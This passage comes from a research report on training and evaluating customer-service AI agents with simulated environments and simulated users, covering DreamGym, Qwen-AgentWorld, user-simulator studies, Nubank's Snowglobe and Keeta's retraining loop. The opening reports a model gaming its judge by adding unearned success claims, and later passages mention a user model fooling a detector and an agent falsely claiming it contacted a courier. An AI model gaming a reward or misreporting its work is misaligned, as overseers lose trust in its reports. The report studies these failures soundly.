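Judges also have biases that training can exploit. When the Qwen Team trained *Qwen-AgentWorld*, another language model scored its predictions. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to add phrases stating that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly, which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that check for correct answers, and by requiring exact matches wherever the right output was certain. A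 refund agent could similarly learn to raise its score by assuring the judge that it had followed the policy.

### DreamGym's case against perfect realism

DreamGym also uses one model for both responses and rewards, but first trains it on recorded interactions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that an agent needs varied, informative experience in which actions have sensible consequences, rather than a perfectly realistic environment.

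The simulator reduces a web page to a short list of its elements and omits the underlying code. Before each prediction, it reads the task, the history and similar past interactions, then reasons about what the action would do. It gives a reward of 1 only when it judges the task complete.

DreamGym also generates new tasks from ones that the agent completes only some of the time. It identifies these original tasks by calculating the variance of the rewards over several attempts. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the attempts, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The method reduces the effort put into tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it relies on the simulator to determine whether each attempt succeeded.

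Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents on the original benchmarks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B with one training algorithm are typical. WebArena, the third benchmark, consists of realistic websites.

| Where the agent trained | Real steps used | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
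| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

Agents trained only in DreamGym take no steps in the real environments, but the simulator learned from recordings of those environments. In ALFWorld, these agents scored lower than agents trained in the real game in all six comparisons, which covered three models and two algorithms. The WebShop results were mixed. DreamGym training plus 5,000 real steps gave a better result than 80,000 real steps alone in nine of the 12 comparisons across both environments.

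DreamGym helped most in WebArena, where the real environment is hard to reset and training in it is slow. Chen and colleagues write that success rates there exceeded 30%, but their results range from 9.1% to 14.5%. These rates are still higher than the 4.8% to 7.3% for agents trained in the real environment.

A simulator may not need to be perfectly realistic, but removing the reasoning step from one simulator lowered the WebShop score of the agent trained in it from 63.9% to 55.8%.

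### Qwen-AgentWorld and the need for hidden state

The Qwen Team's 2026 experiments show more clearly when simulated training fails. They trained agents against Qwen-AgentWorld and tested them with real tools.

On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications, an agent scored 32.4% before training and 31.5% after ordinary training in the simulator. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task. These specified the final state that counted as success and required the simulator to introduce difficulties, such as temporary errors and incomplete results. After training in this version of the simulator, the agent scored 36.1%. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, the score rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with ordinary simulation and to 33.8% with the instructions.

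The team concludes that a simulator needs a detailed description of the environment's hidden state. A model can't answer database queries consistently without a description of what the database contains. But the instructions supplied both facts and deliberate difficulties, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Simulator quality mattered in another test. The team made 4,000 simulated environments from a small set of real runs of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that handles email, files and scheduling. Training in them raised an agent's score on the QwenClawBench benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model not specially trained as a simulator, played the environment instead, the agent scored 47.8.

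For web search, the team deliberately gave up factual realism. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts, and the simulator returned search results consistent with that database. An agent had to search because it couldn't answer from memory. It was also less likely to confuse invented facts with real ones, as it might if the simulator made up plausible pages about real companies.

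On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in tables using the real web, this training raised the score for individual entries from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger model improved less, from 70.1 to 74.0. Over the first 60 steps of training, the smaller agent also did better than an agent that trained with a live search engine and reached 45.6.

The simulator's search summaries left out full answers, so the agent trained in it learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. Real summaries often contained enough information, so the agent trained on the live web dropped to 1.5. Opening more pages may explain the simulator-trained agent's better score, but each page also takes time and money. Comparing only the scores would not show this difference in behaviour.

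### How a simulator that is often wrong can still improve an agent

Much of what these agents learned probably didn't depend on accurate facts. Simia's training raised Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on τ²-bench's retail tasks from 5.3% to 36.3%. An invented customer record can still teach an agent to call tools in the right format, read the result and check the rules before acting. A stronger model already has these skills, which may be why the larger Qwen agent gained less from the fictional environments.

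Reinforcement learning can also tolerate some false rewards, because it compares attempts with one another. Suppose a refund agent can either look up an order first, which really works in 70% of cases, or issue the refund immediately, which works in 40%. If the simulator reverses 20% of outcomes at random, a real success rate q appears as

0.2 + 0.6q.

The two options then appear to work in 62% and 44% of cases. Training needs more attempts because the difference is smaller, but it still favours looking up the order.

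Errors that favour one action are far more harmful than random errors. Suppose the simulator judges every lookup-first attempt correctly but approves 60% of the immediate refunds that should fail. Immediate refunds now appear to work in 76% of cases, so training favours the wrong habit. If the agent tries both options equally often, this simulator misjudges only 18% of attempts, fewer than the simulator with random errors does. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't predict which habit an agent will learn.

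The false "put" in ALFWorld is an error of this kind because the simulator consistently accepts a command that never works. More simulated practice would strengthen the mistake. Training also can't teach an agent rules that the simulator lacks, such as a fraud check that never appeared in the logs.

Researchers don't yet have well-developed ways to find such errors in advance. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but that its fidelity to the real world has been studied too little.

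DreamGym's results suggest finishing with a short period of training in the real environment as a practical remedy. Unsupported commands fail there and earn no reward. A shop with a test copy of its order system could correct its agent's tool calls this way, but it would still need a person or program to play the customer.

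## Simulated users compared with 451 real people

The simulated customer is usually a general-purpose language model prompted with a customer's identity and goals. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how these simulated users differ from people by having both talk to the same agent. The study covers only part of the retraining loop. The simulated users were not built from a company's logs, nobody retrained the agent, and the people were paid participants rather than customers.

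### One agent and two kinds of customer

The conversations took place in τ-bench, the benchmark that τ²-bench later extended. Each of its 165 airline and retail tasks gives the customer a goal and a few facts, such as a name, a ZIP code and an item to return. As in ThinkingBox, the reward is 1 or 0 depending on the final state of the database.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Participants read a task, played the customer in a chat window and then filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which let the researchers compare people with each other. 31 language models also played the customer in the same tasks. Four were specially trained to imitate users or people, and the rest were general-purpose models. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

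### The User-Sim Index

The User-Sim Index scores a simulated user from 0 to 100 by averaging six components. The first four describe behaviour:

- Communication style covers politeness, message length and how much that length varies.
- Information pattern covers how much detail the user gives and how early.
- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty and the kinds of question the user asks.
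- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each component combines several measured habits. If a habit has the value M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48.

The fifth component compares task outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and, for each band, find the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. They average the absolute differences and subtract the result from 100. The sixth component does the same with survey answers, comparing the model's ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations.

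| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's task outcomes as closely as one group of people matched another, but it behaved very differently from them, so an operator should look at the index's components separately. More capable models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

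The behavioural scores are also approximate. They compare averages, so a simulator whose customers are all slightly annoyed could match a population in which most people are calm and a few are furious. The researchers detect habits with word lists and text patterns, and they count frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

### Easier customers and higher success rates

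The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with the four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In a task about returning an air purifier, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again after an error, was unsure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three.

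Two made-up conversations show how such a customer can hide a fault in the refund agent. Suppose someone ordered two kettles and only the second arrived. The simulated user opens with, "Hi! The kettle in order 4471 never arrived. The one in order 4502 came fine." The agent refunds order 4471 and passes the test.

The real customer writes, "kettle never came". The agent finds both orders, picks the more recent one without asking, and says a refund is on its way. The customer replies, "ok thanks", but the agent has refunded the wrong order. The agent avoided this mistake in simulation only because the simulated user said which order they meant before the agent needed to ask.

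Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six simulated success rates from 0% to 100%, and had people in four countries attempt them with the same agent. Participants in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate. Some of the gap between 0% and 30.8% would appear even with a perfect simulator, because each simulated rate came from only five runs and extreme results tend to be partly luck.

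The average simulated success rate across these 18 tasks was 50% by design. Among real users, White speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6%, while Black speakers of African American Vernacular English had 39.4%. An operator who checked only the first group's success rate would think the simulated users were almost perfectly accurate.

### Flattering feedback and a narrow reward

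Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, when answering the survey, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale that spans only two points. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, and its answers indicated more willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so its bias was mainly about the quality of the experience.

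The rule-based reward often disagreed with people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities had almost the same distribution in both groups.

The results show that an agent can improve its reward without improving what customers experience. They don't show that the people were right when they disagreed with the program. A customer can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid. A participant who misread the task could ask for the wrong thing, receive it and report success. τ-bench itself also contains some faulty tasks and rewards.

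### What an agent would learn from simulated users

Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent, so the effect of training on these simulated users is inferred from their results. An agent would probably learn to skip questions that simulated users make unnecessary. Suppose 95% of simulated customers name the right order without being asked, but only 40% of real ones do, and the agent guesses correctly half the time when it doesn't know. Always asking would raise success by 2.5 percentage points in simulation and by 30 points with real customers. If the training score deducts three points for the extra question, the agent will learn not to ask.

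Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did train assistants this way, although for ordinary chat rather than tool use. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model against different simulated users, including a language model playing a role and a model they had fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

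Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

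The role-playing user would also have been a poor basis for choosing between the two trained assistants, which scored 88.5 and 88.7 with it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* had already warned in 2018 that a dialogue policy overfitted to one simulated user may work poorly with another, or with people.

### Borrowing the habits of recorded users

To make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its politeness moved closer to people's, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as they did, and its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks tested.

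*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) took such habits from real conversations instead. It used GPT-4o to write profiles of more than 7,000 people from their WildChat histories. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as to leave out full stops, with examples from the person's messages. A simulated user receives a task and a profile.

To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues recreated 600 WildChat conversations, and a language model judged whether each simulated user matched the original person in five respects. Profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. This understates their effect on four of the five respects, because technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, a large improvement, but simulated users still failed to match the original person in about two-thirds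 of these comparisons.

On τ-bench, profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 percentage points in airline tasks and 3.5 in retail. Some failures revealed a plausible weakness in the agent, as when a terse customer asked it to cancel the reservations "as listed" and it cancelled four instead of two. Others came from errors by the simulated user, such as a customer who was supposed to insist on a refund five times but agreed to cancel at the first request. A lower score therefore isn't necessarily more realistic, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare these results with real people's.

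Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, made that comparison using 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. They also tested their own method, CUE, which learns a numerical summary of how people behave in recorded conversations and turns it into instructions for a simulated user. The table shows the percentage-point difference between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people.

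| Model playing the user | No profile | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

RealUserSim brought the agent's success rate closer to the rate with real people for one model and moved it further away for the other two. With Gemini, a language-model judge rated its users as more natural than those without a profile, even though the success rate became less accurate. This suggests that making simulated users sound natural is not enough to reproduce how often an agent fails with real customers.

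### User models trained on real dialogue

The other remedy is to train a model to write the user's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a summary of what the user wants. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o in the role of the user, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

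UserLM-8b did badly in τ-bench, with a User-Sim Index of 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer. In Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison, the agent's success rate with UserLM-8b differed by 39 percentage points from its rate with people. Suh and colleagues got better results with a similar kind of model, but on writing tasks, where a user can change direction without making the task impossible, whereas a customer service agent fails if the customer forgets an order number.

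In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. They rewarded their model, UserLM-2.0, for communicating the whole request and for fooling a detector meant to tell simulated users from real ones. When they kept the detector fixed, the model learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

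UserLM-2.0 reveals its request at about the same pace as people do. People's first messages contained 56% of the request on average, compared with 70% to 77% for two general-purpose models. Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it covers the request, ends properly and seems natural. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier user model, 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6% for the most complicated requests.

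The test of naturalness is lenient, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as human. On the strictest detector, the model's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 during reinforcement learning, while real conversations scored 96.4. The training clearly made the model better at following a task, but the evidence that it became more realistic is mixed. Gul and colleagues tested it only in chat, without tools or a database.

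### Paid participants as a stand-in for customers

The people in these studies were role-playing customers. A participant acting out a lost parcel has no money at stake, so they may be calmer than a real customer or give up sooner. Participants can also misread their instructions, a problem real customers don't have. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62.2% of failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the extra difficulty that people create in τ-bench may therefore come from the role-play.

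Quality control could have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants did not follow their roles or answer the survey responsibly. This was necessary to exclude careless work, but it may also have removed some of the confused and uncooperative behaviour that real customers show.

The human results also come from one agent, GPT-5.2, with three conversations per task. Participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the simulations with a different agent and found a similar ranking of simulated users, but they did not repeat the human conversations. The study therefore can't show whether testing with simulated users would lead an operator to release the wrong version of an agent.

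An operator with its own customers can avoid some of these problems. Nubank compares simulated conversations with production ones, and Keeta limits what its simulated user knows.

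## Nubank's simulated customers compared with its live tests

Nubank used simulated customers to decide which versions of a support agent to test on real customers. Alcobaça and colleagues configured a simulator with logs of real conversations, compared prompts and models in it, and ran live A/B tests of two changes. Like Facebook's work on video streaming, the study used a company's own logs to build the simulator and tested the results on its own users. No weights were trained in the simulator, so the only optimisation was choosing among prompts and models.

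The study covers two agents. Card Delivery helped customers who were waiting for a new bank card. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes its tools, which retrieved the customer's profile, checked the delivery and ordered a replacement card. Card Delivery's successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests and is Nubank's busiest chat-support agent in Brazil.

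### Configuring the simulator

The simulator, Snowglobe, is a commercial product of Guardrails AI. Two of the study's 16 authors, Shreya Rajpal and Zayd Simjee, work for that company, and AI Engineer's *Snowglobe* lists both among its founders. They have an interest in favorable results for the product, although the study also reports several unfavorable ones.

Alcobaça and colleagues collected 8,000 real conversations with four released versions of Card Delivery. They used 4,000 as a development set to configure the simulator and kept the other 4,000 for testing. Snowglobe can use past conversations to extract what customers ask for, how they write and how common each pattern is. It combines this with a description of the agent and its tools to plan new conversations.

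An orchestrating agent spreads these conversations across different requests and writing styles and creates a persona for each conversation. The persona reads the agent's latest reply before writing its next message. The conversation ends when the persona gets what it wants, can't get it, or reaches a limit.

### Answering tool calls without a database

Nubank's real systems have no record of invented customers, so looking one up would fail. According to Guardrails AI's documentation, engineers mark the tools that need replacing. During a simulation, Snowglobe intercepts calls to those tools and returns invented results in the format the agent expects.

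Snowglobe generates these results without a database. It builds an "agent profile" that describes how the tools relate to one another and what data each should return. Each persona starts with a few facts and a plan for how those facts should change during the conversation. The persona uses these facts and the profile's consistency rules to answer both the agent's messages and its tool calls.

*Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of Maria Souza, a fictional designer who wants her first credit card and writes curt, one-line messages. Snowglobe gives her a fake address, and every tool that looks her up has to return the same one. Otherwise the agent could fail to verify her address even if it did everything correctly.

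The persona supplies both the customer's story and the bank's records, so the two probably agree more often than they would in reality. A real customer might insist that a card never arrived even though the courier recorded a delivery.

Invented results are probably also less reliable when a tool changes something. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to predict the stored data after a tool call. Every model was right at least 97.5% of the time when the call changed nothing, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 22% of the time when it changed one or two items, even though it had the tool's code and the full starting data. The test required an exact match, which is stricter than a support conversation needs, but the results suggest that a simulated delivery lookup is more reliable than a simulated change of address.

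According to Guardrails AI's *Agent Profile Calibration*, Snowglobe updates the profile when a tool's definition changes. If Nubank tightened its limit on replacement cards without changing the tool's definition, the new limit alone would not trigger an update.

### Screening a candidate

Nubank runs the current agent and each candidate under the same simulator settings, and only candidates that meet a preset criterion can go to a live test. Engineers revise or reconsider the rest. Each round tests a hypothesis, for example that a new prompt will reduce unnecessary transfers to human staff. The current agent's conversations remain the baseline until a candidate replaces that agent, and any evaluator engineers add for a new hypothesis must score those conversations too.

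Even with the settings fixed, the comparison may not be completely fair. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an A/B test on simulated users is an observational study, in which the two groups may differ in more than the version they talked to.

Most of the evaluators are language models acting as judges. Gupta and colleagues compared four of Nubank's judges with three of the bank's analysts, and the judges matched the analysts' labels 73% to 89% of the time. The choice of judge can greatly affect the score. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents at the communications company Dialpad, which also used invented tool results. GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on which of five judges scored it, but all five ranked it first among 17 models. This supports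 using judges to compare versions, as Nubank does, more than relying on any single score.

### How closely the simulated customers resembled real ones

Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulator on the four versions of Card Delivery, using 1,000 real test conversations and 250 simulated ones for each. The simulated customers wrote far too much:

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at most 50 words from the customer | 89.0% | 22.4% |
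| Conversations with at least 200 words from the customer | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of words from the customer | 19 | 111 |
| Median number of customer messages | 3 | 6 |

The comparison of 451 real people with simulated users found the same tendency, but Nubank's simulator had real conversations to learn from. It could still miss the failures that terse or ambiguous messages cause.

The researchers also compared the conversations' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On average, simulated conversations were closer to real card-delivery conversations than to real conversations about other topics. This is a weak test, partly because the real agent wrote its half of both the simulated and the real conversations. A much simpler simulator, made by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer and the tools, also passed.

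Seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

### How little four versions can establish

The simulator's ability to rank versions correctly matters more for selecting an agent. Five judges scored each Card Delivery conversation, and the table shows the failure rate averaged across the judges.

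| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| V2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| V3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| V4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked V4 best and V2 worst, but it put V1 and V3 in the wrong order. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real scores, compared with −0.09 for the simpler simulator.

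Alcobaça and colleagues call Snowglobe's correlation high, but four points are very little evidence. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely with four points. The probability of getting one at least as strong as 0.74 in either direction is therefore

p = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26.

The standard approximate 95% confidence interval comes from transforming the correlation r, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and transforming back:

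tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

With r = 0.74 and n = 4, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.99. The data are therefore compatible with almost perfect agreement, but also with a simulator that tends to rank versions backwards.

The ranking leads to a similar conclusion. Four versions can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those are either correct or have just one neighbouring pair swapped. A random order would therefore do at least as well as Snowglobe one time in six.

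Solving this problem requires live results for more versions, not more conversations per version. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the simulated conversations, V4 came out best 96.69% of the time. It is therefore fairly certain that V4 scores highest in Snowglobe, but this is little evidence that Snowglobe would rank the next four versions correctly. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real outcomes across 55 past tests of a food recommendation service. With 55 points, a correlation of 0.74 would have an interval from about 0.59 to 0.84.

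Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between judges' scores and customer satisfaction across Card Delivery versions V0 to V10, but give no coefficient. Nubank's judges could score real conversations, simulated ones or both at that time, so this result doesn't test the simulator separately.

### Wrong order and wrong size

Some ranking mistakes are more serious than others. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure called mean maximum rank violation, which weights each misordered pair by the difference in their real performance, then averages the worst mistake involving each version. For Snowglobe, V1 and V3 each have a violation of 4.5 percentage points and the others have none, so the average is about 2.3 points. The simpler simulator's average is 11.4 points, so Snowglobe would have caused much less serious mistakes on these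 four versions.

How well a simulator ranks different versions of an agent may also depend on what engineers change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot policies in several simulators and on real robots. One simulator's ranking matched the real one exactly when the instructions were altered, but had zero correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. Similarly, a simulator that agrees with live tests on new prompts for a support agent might not agree with them on new models.

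Snowglobe was less accurate about the size of changes. From V1 to V2, the real failure rate rose by 2.9 points, while the simulated rate rose by 22.5. From V1 to V3, the real rate fell by 4.5 points, while the simulated rate barely changed. An engineer relying on the simulator could have discarded V3 even though it was a real improvement over V1. Snowglobe underestimated V1's failure rate and overestimated V2's, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the errors.

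Other simulators have had the same difficulty. *UserArena* (2026) tested eight simulators on two ranking policies that a shopping service had already compared live. All eight correctly predicted which policy would get more clicks, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real difference, and the most accurate was 71%.

### Replacing Card Delivery with Card Management

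Alcobaça and colleagues developed Card Management by testing revisions in the simulator. Their hypothesis was about unnecessary transfers to human staff, which a judge found in 22.4% of the original version's simulated conversations. Three revisions raised the rate to between 28.8% and 34.0%, but the fifth version lowered it to 16.0%.

Nubank then compared Card Management with Card Delivery on real customers, using the self-service rate and the transactional net promoter score. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finish their business without asking for a human. The transactional net promoter score comes from a survey about whether customers would recommend the service. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

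With Card Management, the self-service rate was 4.90 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71) and the promoter score was 36.69 points higher (32.81 to 40.57). Gupta and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its promoter score by passing difficult customers to humans, but the higher self-service rate makes that an unlikely explanation here.

These are large improvements, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the two agents differ in scope. Card Management can resolve requests that Card Delivery was never designed to handle, which alone could please customers. Comparing Card Management's fifth version with its first would have measured the value of the revisions. Measuring what simulation contributed would also require a version that engineers developed without simulation. Gupta and colleagues report similar gains for Card Management, 4.8 and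 38.3 points, and credit them to Nubank's whole evaluation process.

The live test can't be used to measure a sim-to-real gap either, because the simulator compared versions of Card Management on unnecessary transfers, while the live test compared Card Management with a different agent on other measures.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report that simulation made development 4.8 times faster. Ten versions of Card Delivery took an average of 21.2 days each, and five versions of Card Management took an average of 4.4. The speed-up is plausible, because 100 simulated conversations take less than ten minutes. But Card Management began with Card Delivery's prompts and tools, so some of the work was already done. Rajpal and Gupta advertise a twentyfold speed-up without saying what they compared.

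### Choosing a model in simulation

Nubank's test of a replacement model is a cleaner comparison because both versions did the same job. Card Management was using GPT-5.2. The researchers tried 29 configurations of the agent, varying the model, the amount of reasoning and the numerical precision, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, with reasoning turned on. Its simulated failure rates were not uniformly better:

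| Simulated failure rate | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right information from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Status checks | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The 35.2% failure rate on status checks would be a serious weakness in an agent that tells people where their card is. The researchers report that these failures became less common after they revised the prompt, but they don't give the new rate.

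In the live test, the Qwen version's self-service rate was 8.82 points higher than the GPT-5.2 version's (7.95 to 9.69). Its promoter score was 1.21 points lower, but the interval ran from 3.97 points lower to 1.55 points higher, so there was no clear change in satisfaction, though a drop of almost four points remains possible. The 95th-percentile response time also fell by 25%.

The higher self-service rate fits the simulator's prediction that Qwen would complete more conversations. But the prompt changed after the screening, so the published failure rates don't describe the version customers used. The simulator was most clearly useful for finding the status-check problem before it reached customers. It also revealed tool-call failures and a server configured without the software needed to interpret tool calls.

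Trying many configurations makes it easier to choose one that was merely lucky. In six repeated runs of a single configuration, the combined failure score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If 29 equally good configurations had that much noise, the best would look about 4.5 points better than average by chance. Some effects were much larger than this noise. Turning reasoning on in another model, Nemotron 3 Super, lowered the combined score from 42.9 to 31.3, while changing numerical precision made no detectable difference.

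The live test protected Nubank against choosing a candidate that had won in the simulator by luck, but it couldn't reveal good candidates that the simulator had wrongly rejected. CausalSim's developers found such an error in ordinary replay, which would have rejected a streaming policy that later did well with real viewers. To measure how often its simulator makes this error, Nubank would have to test some rejected candidates live, which would expose customers to agents it expects to be worse.

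### What happens after the tool call

Snowglobe tests whether the agent makes the right tool call and responds sensibly to the result, but not whether Nubank's systems would carry out the request. Alcobaça and colleagues list the backend's behaviour, latency, persistent state and side effects as untested. Tools that only read information, such as help-article search, can stay connected to the real system.

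Suppose the agent orders a replacement card, the real system times out after accepting the order, and the agent tries again. The customer could receive two cards. A simulated tool might return two consistent confirmations, which would hide the problem. Gupta and colleagues describe how Nubank guards against such duplicates outside the simulator, by designing its tools so that repeating a call has no further effect.

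The simulation also keeps no state between conversations. A customer might change their address on Monday and ask about a delivery on Thursday, but the simulated conversations share no database that would carry the change forward.

Live A/B tests use the real systems, but Nubank's two measures could miss some of these faults. A conversation can count as self-service even if the replacement card never ships, and the customer answers the survey immediately after the conversation, before finding out.

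## Keeta's customer-service model and its repeated retraining

Keeta has gone through the retraining loop five times, compared with once for Facebook's streaming policy. Each time, Keeta retrained its customer-service model on failures from the previous version's live conversations. Its process, CARE, uses simulation only to test each new version before a live comparison, and the simulated cases come from Keeta's written rules instead of its logs.

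The agent handles missing items, late deliveries, refunds and cancellations in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four smaller Gulf states. In Brazil, Keeta grew from 11 cities to 32 in a year, according to Yicai Global's *Meituan’s Overseas Food Delivery Business Keeta Triples Its Coverage in Brazil* (2026). GPT-5.4 was serving these customers when the project began. Jiang and colleagues wanted to replace it with CARE-31B, a smaller model that Meituan runs itself. They calculate that a complete switch lowers the cost per service order by 70.5%.

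The team made the first version, V0, by training the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-IT on about 15,000 logged conversations. A screening model first removed conversations with visible mistakes, such as an agent claiming to have contacted a courier when it hadn't. One kind of problem made up 37.8% of an early sample, so the team set quotas to give rarer problems and smaller regions more weight. The team then used each version's failures to train the next.

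### Finding a failure in a live conversation

On 1 August 2026, a customer in Saudi Arabia told V0 that they had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The order was from a restaurant that Jiang and colleagues call Merchant A. The agent asked the customer to choose the order, and the app suggested one from a different restaurant, Merchant B. The customer replied that they had ordered from Merchant A, but the agent looked up the Merchant B order and reported that it had been delivered.

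The customer corrected the agent again. This time the agent acknowledged the mistake in its message, but the card that followed still showed the Merchant B order. The customer pressed confirm, and the agent passed them to a human without having checked the right order.

An external frontier model inspects CARE-31B's conversations around the clock, so CARE-31B never evaluates its own conversations. The external model first ranks conversations by how much visible evidence of a mistake they contain. Keeta can't examine them all closely, so it selects the most suspicious ones plus some borderline and low-ranked ones, which may reveal new kinds of failure. An analysis step then describes what went wrong and links each conclusion to evidence, and an independent reviewer challenges the conclusions. The inspecting model's prompts omit customers' identities, which version was running, and whether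 another system had already marked the conversation as bad.

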